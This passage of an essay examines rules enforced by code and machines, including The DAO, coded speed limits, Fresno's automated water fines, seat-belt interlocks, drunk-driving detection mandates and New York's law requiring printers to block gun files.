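**Could the people affected see the rule?** They could read all of the code, which no one could do with Content ID or Robodebt. Some experts did, and in May 2016 three researchers called for a moratorium on The DAO because of weaknesses in its voting system. In June, days before the attack, programmers publicly discussed the type of flaw that the attacker later used, and one of the organisers assured investors that their money was safe. Most investors had presumably relied on the English description, though the terms told them not to. Perel and Elkin-Koren's doubt about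 publishing code seems right here, since the attacker profited most from reading it.

No single person could decline to apply The DAO's or Tornado Cash's contracts in a particular case. The network as a whole could override them, and did so for The DAO. A validator could refuse to process a Tornado Cash transaction, but that left it for the next validator to process.

People challenged The DAO's outcome through the fork, while Tornado Cash users went to ordinary courts to challenge the government's sanctions, not the program. Those who understood the code best used it to take other people's money, and the victims then needed politics or the police. This differs from Wu's account, which would suggest that skilled people simply escape the rules and leave everyone else bound by them.

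The DAO's investors waited 33 days for the fork, faster than any correction to copyright filters or welfare software. The Treasury took two years and seven months to lift its sanctions on Tornado Cash, which a court had found it had no power to impose. The DAO's investors got their remedy quickly because the people who wrote Ethereum's software knew many of them, and some had invested themselves. The owners of the ether that froze in 2017 have gone nine years without a remedy from the same network.

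## An experiment in coding a speed limit

The DAO's rules were written as code from the start, but Colorado's programmers had to translate welfare law into code, and they got hundreds of rules wrong. A speed limit should be much easier to code than welfare law, which is full of exceptions, because the program only has to compare two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested that expectation in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), later a chapter in the collection *Robot Law*. Hartzog is a law professor, and the other three taught at West Point, the US military academy.

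### Fifty-two programs for one commute

The researchers took speed data for a drive of about an hour from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and compiled realistic speed limits to go with it. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), they gave both sets of data to 52 third-year computer science students at West Point. Each student worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that would detect violations and issue mock tickets.

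The researchers told one group simply to implement "the letter of the law". Other groups received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy, and one of these groups also heard it explained aloud.

For this single commute, the students' programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. Students who had followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would have, since most officers ignore the first 5 or 10 mph over the limit.

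Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in a backdoor exception for herself.

### What the speed limit leaves open

A programmer first has to decide how far over the limit a driver can go. The posted limit is 55, which suggests no tolerance, but the Prius sometimes exceeded it on hills even with cruise control set to exactly 55. A program without any tolerance would punish a driver who had done everything she could to comply. Existing systems make similar allowances. Red-light cameras, for example, often ignore cars that enter the junction within one or two tenths of a second after the light turns red.

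Sensors also make errors. If a sensor is accurate to within 2 mph, a reading of 56 may come from a car doing 54. The programmer can subtract 2 from every reading, average several readings together, or trust the sensor and let drivers complain.

The programmer also has to decide what counts as one offence. An officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket, so the law has rarely had to specify whether ten minutes of speeding is one violation or hundreds. With a sensor that records speed continuously, she has to choose, and to decide whether a longer violation deserves a bigger fine.

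Weather and emergencies are harder still to handle. Like the speed limiter, a program that has only the car's speed and the speed limit cannot recognise a dash to the emergency room. It also cannot catch someone driving 55 mph in thick fog, which may well be illegal, since American states commonly require drivers to go no faster than conditions safely allow. A programmer could add weather data, but then she would have to decide how many miles per hour to take off the limit for fog.

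A simplified example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a sensor records a car's speed once a second for a minute, on a road with a 55 mph limit. The car does 54 for ten seconds, 58 for fifteen, 55 for five, 62 for twenty, and 54 for the last ten. Each ticket costs $100.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading above 55 | 35 | $3,500 |
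| Every unbroken stretch above 55 | 2 | $200 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 60 | 1 | $100 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 65 | 0 | $0 |

Counting every reading follows the text, though it sounds absurd, because the car was over the limit at each of those 35 moments. It also makes the fine depend on the equipment. A sensor that takes two readings a second would double the fine to $7,000 for the same driving.

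Counting each unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence is closer to how most people would describe it, but someone who holds 62 for an hour would get one ticket, while someone who keeps slowing to 55 and drifting up again could get dozens. A programmer could sensibly fix this unfairness by treating violations within, say, ten minutes of each other as one offence, but no legislature would have voted on that rule.

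### How far the result carries

The experiment shows that a speed limit can be clear to everyone who reads the sign and still be coded in many different ways. Each program applies its version to every driver alike, so it can look neutral even though its programmer has already made decisions that people could dispute. Shay and her co-authors concluded that someone with real authority to make rules should make these decisions. They warned governments against leaving the coding to outside contractors, and wanted detailed specifications, rigorous testing, a body to set standards, and code that anyone could examine.

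Whoever writes a specification still has to make choices, such as what tolerance to allow, but an official can make them once, in public, instead of leaving them to each programmer. The law professor Harry Surden, who moderated the conference session on the paper, pointed out that officials often don't do this. The tax program TurboTax contains many judgments about what tax law means, and he said the US tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

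The design has limits. Nobody paid a fine, and the programmers were students, not officials, and had no colleagues to consult. Some of the more extreme results may have come from ordinary bugs. A police force that mailed one driver 35 tickets for a minute's driving would get complaints within days, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much variation would survive in a working system. Somebody would still have to make just as many decisions, but the experiment offers no evidence on how drivers would challenge them or how long a correction would take.

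Professionals with more time and money have had similar trouble. In *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) studied how Major League Baseball automated the strike zone, the invisible box above home plate that a pitcher aims for. The rulebook defines the zone by the batter's body, from just below the kneecap to halfway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. Twelve high-speed cameras can track the ball, yet the league took seven years to settle which zone the machine should enforce and how to use the machine in a game. The machine's zone is a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, with its top and bottom set at fixed percentages of the batter's height.

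The league knows that the enforced strike zone differs from the written one. Umpires had never enforced the rulebook zone exactly either, so engineers couldn't simply treat the text as the right answer. They also had to satisfy players, umpires and fans. Fans still praised the machine for making correct calls. Wang and colleagues argue that such a system is better regarded as the rule itself than as an approximation of it.

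### A statute with a right answer

A speed limit can be coded in several defensible ways, so differences between programs do not prove that anyone made a mistake. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) used a statute that does have a right answer, at least in part. They asked fifteen small teams to turn an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that tells people whether bankruptcy can cancel their debts. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

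The extract covers debts from fraud, family support such as alimony, and student loans. Courts agree that each debt needs a separate decision, so someone who owes both alimony and a student loan should get an answer about each. Only two of the fifteen programs handled this correctly, one from a team with a law student and one from a team without. Legal training didn't solve the problem, though these numbers are too small to rule out that it helps a little.

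The recordings of the teams at work suggest why. Many of the computer scientists thought the task was easy, and they spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 for the law students. One pair worked out that, on their reading, a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan. They agreed this didn't seem right, but thought it was what the text said. The law students understood the statute better and drew up outlines or flowcharts for their partners to code. But in half the mixed teams, they didn't help test the finished program, so they missed the chance to catch mistakes.

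The programs also tended to be too harsh. A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". American judges use two different tests for this, and the programs generally made the standard sound stricter than it is. The participants did not notice their errors. Escher and colleagues found them by trying the programs on invented debtors with different combinations of debts, much as Citron wanted welfare agencies to do with imaginary applicants.

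The study acknowledges that students working for a few hours are a poor guide to how a large software company would work. The sessions also took place in 2021, before programmers could get much help from AI models. A current model would probably get the structure of the bankruptcy statute right. It still couldn't find the correct tolerance for a speed limit by reading the law, because the law often doesn't contain one.

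### Should enforcement stay inefficient?

Two years after the speed-limit paper, the same four researchers argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately preserve human judgment and inefficiency at another. They divide enforcement into surveillance (detecting a possible offence), analysis (deciding who is guilty) and action (imposing the punishment). A red-light camera system can do all three by photographing the car, looking up its owner, and printing and posting the ticket. A city that installs cameras might, for example, have an officer consider each case before a ticket goes out.

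Legislatures wrote many laws on the assumption that the police would miss some offences and forgive others. If the police catch a habitual speeder on one trip in 50 and the fine is $200, speeding costs him an average of $4 a trip. If cameras catch him every time, it costs him $200 a trip, which is fifty times as much under the same law.

The expense of enforcement also restrains the authorities. A police force that has to pay officers to watch and judge people will save its effort for offences that matter, but this restraint disappears when another ticket costs almost nothing. Conti, Hartzog and colleagues called such inefficiencies natural safeguards against abuse in *A Conservation Theory of Governance for Automated Law Enforcement*, an earlier version of the argument. Automation also creates an imbalance, since a machine can issue a ticket in an instant, while the driver may have to give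 up a day to contest it.

Like Calo, Hartzog and colleagues also value disobedience, but that argument is much less persuasive for speed limits, which hardly anyone breaks in protest.

A government could instead write leniency into the program. Hartzog and colleagues are wary of this because someone would have to decide in advance which offences to forgive, and they hope inefficiency will avoid the need to "set principles of forgiveness in stone". But unwritten forgiveness doesn't reach everyone equally. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), the economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello studied speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol. Officers there often reduce a driver's fine by recording a speed just below the point at which it rises. Minority drivers received this leniency less often than white drivers, and Goncalves and Mello estimated that about four in ten officers discriminated.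 The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh argued in 2007 for automating traffic enforcement, partly to take such discretion away from the police. Hartzog and colleagues accept that more consistent decisions can reduce bias, but still think the wider dangers justify keeping people involved.

Inefficiency may also lead to more deaths. By December 2021, speeding at fixed cameras in 750 New York City school zones had fallen by 73% on average, according to city figures in *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026). The figure covers only places with cameras, where drivers have the most reason to slow down, but children cross the road there. If reviewing each case meant the city sent far fewer tickets, some of the benefit would presumably disappear.

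New York's cameras also show that enforcement can be lenient without being inefficient. State law allows a ticket only if the car was more than 10 mph over the limit, and the fine is $50, with no points on the driver's licence. Every driver gets the same tolerance and can look it up, and the small fine suits a system that catches so many people. These rules address much of the worry about punishments that grow fifty times heavier. They don't help the woman driving to the emergency room at 20 mph over the limit. She needs someone with the power to cancel her ticket. Hartzog and colleagues defend both inefficiency and human judgment, but her case requires only human judgment.

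Baseball has kept human judgment in a different way. Umpires still call every pitch, and a team that disagrees can appeal to the machine, whose call is final. A team can keep appealing until it has lost two challenges. In a league survey in 2024, 54% of players and coaches preferred this system, 38% wanted umpires alone, and 8% wanted the machine to make every call. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%, in the same order. On YouTube, by contrast, Content ID makes the claim first, and a person may review it later.

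Letting people decide first works in baseball because a batter knows at once when an umpire has made a bad call. It would also help a driver whom an officer wrongly accused of speeding, if a sensor had recorded her true speed. It would not help the Florida drivers who missed out on a favour, because the machine would confirm that they were speeding.

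## Automatic enforcement that the public rejected: car interlocks and water fines

Hartzog and colleagues wanted governments to keep automated enforcement inefficient on purpose, and American voters have twice forced governments to do so. In 1974 Congress banned a federal requirement that cars not start until people had fastened their seat belts, about fourteen months after it took effect. In 2019 the city council of Fresno, California, banned fines based on water-meter readings, nine months after the first notices went out. The speed of both bans is evidence against the idea that built-in rules escape political contest.

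### Cars that would not start

By the early 1970s new American cars had seat belts, but many people didn't wear them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car safety standards, wanted protection that worked without the driver's help, such as airbags. Carmakers could install an ignition interlock until that became compulsory, and they chose to do so, according to the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001).

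The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) describes the seat-belt interlock standard, which took effect on 15 August 1973 for cars of the 1974 model year. The engine would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches. A buzzer sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip. Drivers had silenced earlier reminder systems by fastening the belt behind them or tying a knot in it to keep it pulled out, and the interlock was supposed to prevent both tricks.

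The interlock's passenger-seat sensor could also mistake a dog or a heavy bag of groceries for a person and keep the car from starting. Some owners had the device disconnected, and many others complained to Washington. According to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who co-wrote a history of American car safety regulation, Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when President Nixon had the prosecutor investigating him fired.

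Congress ended the requirement on 27 October 1974. Under the ban, as it stood in the U.S. Code (2009), no federal safety standard could "require or allow" a carmaker to comply by using a seat-belt interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Congress had no general objection to regulating cars, since the same law otherwise made safety rules stricter, for example by making carmakers repair certain defects free of charge. Ten years later New York became the first state to require people to wear seat belts, and almost every other state followed. Those laws also met resistance but survived. People may have found an order to wear a belt easier to accept than a machine that left them no choice, though attitudes to seat belts had also changed by then.

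A column in The Detroit Bureau, a car-industry news site, argued 35 years later that Congress had been wrong, and estimated that its decision had caused about 175,000 unnecessary deaths. That number seems less certain than the column suggests, because it depends on how many drivers would have kept the device working. But seat belts save lives, and some people probably died because Congress gave in. A backlash is much better evidence that a rule annoys people than that the rule is bad.

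The ban has also lasted more than fifty years, while the interlock lasted fourteen months. Congress relaxed the ban in 2012, so a standard may now allow interlocks, but under *49 U.S.C. § 30124* it still may not require them. This history is evidence against the assumption that laws are easier to change than machines.

### Cars that would check for alcohol

In November 2021 Congress ordered something similar for drunk drivers. Section 24220 of that year's infrastructure law gave NHTSA three years to require new passenger cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the car's operation. The system must work "passively", without the driver blowing into a tube or doing anything else. It could measure alcohol directly, infer impairment from how the person drives, or do both.

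NHTSA missed the deadline. It had not even proposed a rule by October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026). The agency explained why in its February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*. It remained committed to issuing a standard, but knew of no product on sale that detected alcohol impairment both passively and accurately, and considered the error rate around the legal limit unacceptably high. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warned that even a 99.9% accurate system could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes annually.

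Simple multiplication gives an even larger number:

227 billion trips × 0.1% = 227 million mistakes

The same report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. At this error rate, the system would stop sober drivers almost twice as often as drunk ones. NHTSA's lower figure may account for most sober drivers being far below the limit, which should make them easier to clear. But 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the limit. The car would also need a safe way to respond if it detected impairment during a journey, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

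Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In November 2023 the House of Representatives voted 229 to 201 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to cut off funding for the mandate (The Federalist, 2023). Massie tried again on 22 January 2026 and lost by 268 to 164 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). IBTimes UK reports that 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in opposing him. CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles* attributes the margin partly to a 15-year campaign by Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD).

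Keith Self, a Texas Republican, said the January vote would let the government "shut off your car whenever it wants". Section 24220 doesn't provide for that. It requires the car to respond to its own sensors, and MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) points out that the law does not authorise anyone to collect or share drivers' data. But the worry isn't absurd, given the court order to disable EchoStar's recorders. Opponents have kept trying to repeal the mandate. Chip Roy of Texas drafted a repeal amendment in April, and in July Scott Perry of Pennsylvania was promoting a repeal bill on grounds of privacy and cost, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

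The political contest here began years before any car could enforce the rule, because Congress had openly required it by statute. That fits Ződi and Bódig's view that people can challenge a built-in rule through the law that requires it. The mandate also won by a wider margin in 2026 than in 2023, so a public backlash is not inevitable. Drunk drivers kill other people, whereas a seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it. But the mandate has not yet stranded anybody, and members of Congress may hear from more constituents if it does.

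### Fines from a water meter

Since the mid-1990s, Fresno had limited outdoor watering in summer to three nights a week. Five part-time inspectors, known as water cops, enforced the limit. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 68% of households broke the limit at least once in the summer of 2016, and that the city punished only 0.4% of violations.

The city already had smart meters at all its single-family homes, which sent in readings every fifteen minutes. The meters measured how much water a household used but not what for, so officials treated use of more than 300 gallons in an hour when watering was banned as garden watering. This was a rough measure, and 176 callers later disputed notices because they had been filling, draining or using a pool, pond or spa. The city also had to decide when repeated violations count as one offence, a question that had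 divided the students who coded a speed limit. It chose to punish only the first violation in a month.

Browne and colleagues, four economists, worked with the city to test automatic fines before extending them to everyone. They randomly assigned households to twelve groups for a pilot from July to September 2018. Three groups stayed under the water cops, and nine got automatic enforcement. Under the full schedule of fines, a household received a warning in the first month with a violation, a $50 fine in the second and $100 in the third. Some groups faced half or a quarter of those amounts. The threshold in the automated groups was 300, 500 or 700 gallons an hour. The control group, with water cops and full fines, contained 45% of households, and each of the others about 5%. The main analysis covered 88,904 households.

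Automation raised the share of households fined from 0.1% to 14.3%, more than a hundredfold. Compliance improved modestly, with violations falling by 17%, from about 3.7 to 3.1 per household each month. Water use fell by about 3%. Still, automated enforcement across the whole city would have saved an estimated 174 million gallons in three months, and the households subject to it in the pilot kept using less water for at least two months after the pilot ended.

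The paper reports that complaints and disputes rose by 1,102%, though the control group's complaint rate in its results table implies a rise of about 640%. Both percentages sound dramatic, but automation added only about eight complaining households per thousand each month.

Those households were enough to end the programme. The city sent its first notices on 18 July and suspended penalties from 1 to 12 August so that staff could catch up with the calls. Residents also called members of the city council, some of whom compared the system to "Big Brother". The city stopped issuing fines the day after the pilot ended, and did not resume until May 2020. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to cut the maximum fine from $200 to $100, allow more hours of watering, raise the threshold to 400 gallons and forbid fines based on meter readings, which returned enforcement to the water cops.

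### What people objected to

Fresno only partly supports Grant's remark that strict enforcement gets bad laws repealed. The council relaxed the watering rule but kept it, and got rid of the strict enforcement instead. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", because the law satisfies the activists who wanted it and most other people can ignore it. In Fresno, lenient enforcement had let an unpopular rule survive for more than twenty years, which is a problem for the argument that leniency helps expose bad rules.

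People might have been just as angry if the city had hired enough water cops to fine 14% of households. One comparison suggests that automation mattered. Among households that received a warning, those in the automated groups were about 50% more likely to call the city than those in the control group. But this isn't conclusive, because the water cops may have caught a different kind of household. Many callers said the meter was faulty or they didn't want the city to use their data. Others disliked the pilot itself, including its random thresholds, which a permanent scheme would not have had.

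The size of the fines made little difference to water use or complaints, possibly because fines appeared only on the following month's water bill and the first violation cost nothing. The threshold mattered much more. The table compares the three automated groups that faced full fines with the control group.

| Threshold (gallons an hour) | Extra households fined, per 100 | Fall in water use | Extra households complaining each month, per 1,000 |
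|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26 | 6.3% | 19 |
| 500 | 10 | 3.6% | 7 |
| 700 | 4 | 1.5% | 2 |

The city could have avoided most of the complaints by choosing 700 gallons, but it would also have given up most of the water savings. The 1.5% fall in water use in that group was small enough to be due to chance.

### Why the public could win

On Wu's account, drivers should have paid mechanics to disconnect the interlock and left the letter-writing to others. But writing a letter takes little effort, and angry people don't always work out whether it is worth sending. Because the interlock came with every new car, members of Congress across the country would have heard from annoyed drivers at about the same time, without anyone having to organise them.

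The cause of the trouble was also obvious. A driver whose car started as soon as she buckled her belt knew that the interlock had stopped it. In Fresno, each automated notice listed the time of the violation, the amount of water used and the threshold, so the household knew what to dispute. Australians who received a robodebt got no such explanation, which may be one reason that scheme lasted so much longer.

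Finally, people could take their complaints to an elected body with the power to stop the system. Congress controls what NHTSA may require, and Fresno's council controlled the city's fines. YouTube's users far outnumber Fresno's residents, but they can't vote out the managers who run Content ID.

### Who gets left behind

A more pessimistic reading is that backlash protects large groups but not small ones. Americans rejected interlocks for everyone, but they accept them for people convicted of drunk driving, who may have to pass a breath test before the car will start. NHTSA supports state laws that require these devices, and the American motoring organisation AAA recommends them for all such offenders in its *Prevent Impaired Driving Advocacy Toolkit* (2026). In 2026 New York joined the states that put speed limiters on some repeat speeders' cars. Fix (2026) warns in *The latest 'solution'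 to reckless driving could limit freedom for all* that the threshold of 16 violations could later fall to 10. Lowering it gradually would avoid annoying too many voters at once.

These drivers are not a fair test, however, because each has a record of dangerous or illegal driving and usually had a chance to contest the accusation. The device may also be a lenient alternative to losing a licence. The women with cancer in Colorado are a better example. They had done nothing wrong and still waited almost two years for programmers to correct their Medicaid rules.

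The number of people affected does not fully explain who wins either. Robodebt affected several times as many people as there were households in Fresno's pilot. In Fresno, wealthy households and heavy water users accounted for a disproportionate share of the extra calls, although automation reduced water use by roughly the same percentage at every income level. The complaints were fairly few, but they succeeded partly because they came from people politicians tend to listen to. The counter-reading is therefore close to the truth, but influence seems to matter at least as much as numbers.

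The impaired-driving mandate could create a small group of its own that bears most of the errors. If sensors erred at random, most drivers would eventually get stuck, and Congress would hear complaints. But some proposed systems look for signs such as eye movements and facial features. If they repeatedly misread the same few people, perhaps those with a drooping eyelid or an unusual gaze, everyone else could drive for years without noticing a problem.

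### The five questions

NHTSA set the conditions under which a 1974 car would start, so the public knew whom to blame. In Fresno, city officials chose the 300-gallon threshold, and the council later raised it to 400. Elected politicians rarely vote on a number inside a program, but their constituents had seen this threshold in their notices. Nobody has yet written the exact rule a machine would use to detect impaired drivers.

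Drivers could see what the interlock required, and Fresno mailed households an explanation before the pilot began. A system that infers drunkenness from a driver's face would be much harder to understand, even if NHTSA published the standard it had to meet.

**Could anyone decline to apply the rule?** Nobody could waive the interlock for a driver rushing to the hospital, though she could start the car by fastening her belt. Fresno's staff cancelled some notices after they were issued, and the city could suspend the fines. Section 24220 does not require a way for a wrongly blocked driver to override the system.

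Lawsuits achieved little in either case, and letters, phone calls and votes worked better. Chrysler failed to overturn the regulations that led to the interlock, and in 2006 a court dismissed a suit by a taxpayers' group to stop Fresno from installing water meters.

Fresno suspended penalties two weeks after its first notices, but only to clear a backlog of calls. That was faster than the rescue of The DAO's investors. The permanent ban took nine months, and the repeal of the interlock took fourteen months. Both were much quicker than the correction of Robodebt, even though Robodebt took money that people did not owe, while most households fined in Fresno had probably broken the rule.

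## New York's law on gun-blocking 3D printers

Congress required cars to detect drunk drivers before anyone sold a device that could do so reliably, and New York has done something similar with 3D printers. The printers build objects from digital designs, usually by laying down thin layers of plastic. On 27 May 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a state budget that will eventually ban shops from selling any printer that doesn't block the printing of guns. Nobody has yet written the rule the printers will apply, and the ban will probably not take effect before 2029.

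### What the law orders

Part C of the budget bill (S.9005-C/A.10005-C) added two sections to New York law. The first, *Three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026), forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". The second, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines this as technology that will not start a print job until a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part.

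Those parts include an unfinished frame or receiver (the body that holds a gun's other parts together) and anything "designed and intended" to turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that carve objects out of a solid block. EFF (2026) pointed out that car, aircraft and medical manufacturers use these machines.

Four groups share the work of writing the rule:

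1. The legislature wrote the definitions and the sales ban.
2. A working group will recommend minimum standards. It must include experts in 3D printing, AI, gun regulation and consumer safety. State officials had 90 days to convene it, and it then has a year to report.
3. The Division of Criminal Justice Services, a state agency, has nine months after that to issue binding performance standards.
4. Manufacturers will have a further year to build or buy an algorithm that meets the standards before the ban begins.

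If everyone takes all the time allowed, the ban will begin in about May 2029. But the ban can't begin without rules from the Division, and if the working group decides that blocking technology is not "technologically feasible", the Division doesn't have to write any until the group changes its mind.

The law doesn't define "feasible". An algorithm that catches every gun part but also refuses a third of all plumbing parts would be feasible to build, though few people would want it. So the working group will have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, which is a political question as much as a technical one.

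The law allows, but doesn't require, the Division to create a state library of gun parts and share it with manufacturers and other experts who develop the technology. The library can include scans of guns that police have seized. News reports generally describe the algorithm as comparing each design with this library, but the law doesn't require that either. A manufacturer might use the library as a list of forbidden shapes, or as examples for training a model that also recognises new designs.

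### Why shape matching blocks harmless parts

Many design files describe an object's surface as a mesh of tiny triangles. From this, a program can work out a tube's length and wall thickness, but not what the tube is for. The program can measure how closely the shape resembles known gun parts and refuse anything above a chosen level of similarity. Lowering that level catches more gun parts but also blocks more harmless objects.

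Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, quotes an employee of Physna, a company that develops geometric search technology, who considers it ready for this use. However, geometry does not show what an object's owner intends to do with it. In the same article, Rory Mir of EFF warned that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble an auto sear, a small part that makes a semi-automatic weapon fire continuously.

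As with the sensors for drunk drivers, even a low error rate can produce many mistakes, because most people don't print guns. Suppose New Yorkers start 10 million print jobs a year on the new printers, and 10,000 of those are gun parts. The algorithm catches 95% of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else:

gun parts blocked = 10,000 × 95% = 9,500

harmless prints blocked = 9,990,000 × 1% = 99,900

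The printers would block more than ten harmless objects for every gun part. If the algorithm wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless prints, they would block about as many harmless objects as gun parts. The legislature didn't choose between these results, though somebody could reasonably accept either, since a gun can kill and a blocked wall hanger usually means a trip to the shop.

Better software won't remove all the difficulty, because the legal categories are unsettled. In August 2026, federal judge Reed O'Connor in Texas ruled on a federal regulation about when an unfinished gun part counts as a firearm. He found terms such as "readily" convertible too vague to tell people what was illegal. His ruling protects only the plaintiffs and doesn't affect New York's law. But Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means*, notes that printer manufacturers may have to encode distinctions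 that courts haven't settled.

### Nobody to appeal to

Neither section of the law gives the owner of a blocked printer a way to appeal. The remedies all concern printers that lack the technology. The attorney general can sue the seller, a gun-industry business that breaks the ban owes $5,000 for each product, and anyone harmed by a violation can claim damages. A manufacturer may therefore be sued for blocking too little but risks only annoying its customers by blocking too much. Competition might still discourage excessive blocking, since customers don't want printers that keep blocking their prints. The Division could also require a way to appeal when it writes the rules.

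In New York, a print can't start until the algorithm has cleared it. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the opposite approach to upload filters, holding that doubtful material should stay online.

The law exempts only buyers who hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, and they must first get written permission from the attorney general. Schools and sculptors therefore can't buy an unrestricted printer.

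### The case for blocking, and the case against

Supporters point to the growth in homemade guns, which often have no serial number and let the maker avoid a background check. Police forces recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes and reported them to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to US Department of Justice figures that Lieb cites. The figures don't show how many of these guns were 3D-printed. Many people build guns from kits, and police may also have become better at reporting homemade guns.

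Individual cases give more direct evidence that people use printers to make guns. *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), a statement from the gun-safety group Everytown, reports that police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose, California. Police also think the man who killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in 2024 probably used a printed gun. A decent printer now costs a few hundred dollars. In ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said the law could be "a complete game changer".

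Critics doubt that the technology will work. Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, compared the proposal with digital locks on films and music, because both try to stop a general-purpose computer from doing particular things. The comparison is useful but misses an important difference. Once one person breaks the lock on a film, everyone else can download the copy, whereas each gun still has to be made, so blocking that stops only some people could still reduce the number of guns. According to Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, supporters are betting that a little friction will put off most would-be gunmakers. They may be right, but no other state had tried this before New York passed the law.

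The Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it a political statement.

EFF worries more about what happens if manufacturers do install the technology. They could use it to justify making their printers accept only files from their own software, which would shut out competitors. If the check runs on a company's server, the company also receives every design its customers print, including designs for unreleased products. The National Rifle Association (NRA) objects that Americans have always made their own guns and that the law burdens only people who obey it.

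### California leaves the decision to a standards body

California's bill, AB 2047, began as a stricter version of the same idea. Under earlier drafts recorded in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice would have written the performance standards itself, certified algorithms and published a list of approved printers. Sellers would have faced penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and disabling the technology in order to make guns would have been a crime. One draft required "a high degree of accuracy" but directed officials not to expect algorithms to catch every forbidden file.

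In August 2026 lawmakers removed almost all of this. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the department to check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM International has published a standard for stopping 3D printers from making guns. ASTM is a private organisation that writes technical standards for industry. If its standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and a sales ban follows a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

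The state Senate passed this version by 30 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 60 to 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September. His office's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) lists printed guns among the "emerging threats" that his new gun laws address.

Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard because reliable detection is impossible, so the law will never have any effect. That is too confident, since ASTM could publish a modest standard for catching the most widely shared designs. In Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), he speculated about the reason for the August changes. He suggested that legislators who doubted the technology still didn't want to be seen voting against gun safety, so they passed the bill and left ASTM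 to take the blame if nothing happened. If he is right, this is a variation on what Lessig feared. The legislature acted openly, but a private body that voters can't remove will determine whether the law ever operates.

### How printers learned to recognise banknotes

Machines have blocked the copying of banknotes for decades, which is an obvious precedent for gun-blocking printers. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed that a colour photocopier would not reproduce banknotes. He traced this to a pattern of five small rings that appears on many currencies, and named it the EURion constellation. Central banks had not publicly explained the pattern.

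Image software followed around the start of 2004, when customers found that the newest version of Photoshop would not open pictures of banknotes. Its maker, Adobe, confirmed that it had quietly added detection software at the request of a group of central banks, but would not discuss how the software worked. No American legislature had voted on the restriction. American law allows one-sided colour pictures of banknotes that are much larger or smaller than the real thing, so the software could also block a designer working on a legal advertisement.

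Some customers were furious, but the detection stayed, probably because so few people ever need to copy a banknote.

Banknotes are also much easier to detect than guns. EFF contrasts the highly specific design of paper currency with the endless variety of shapes that can work as part of a gun. Central banks design their notes and can add a mark for machines to find, but nobody adds such a mark to an illegal gun. The success of banknote detection is therefore little evidence that New York's algorithm will work.

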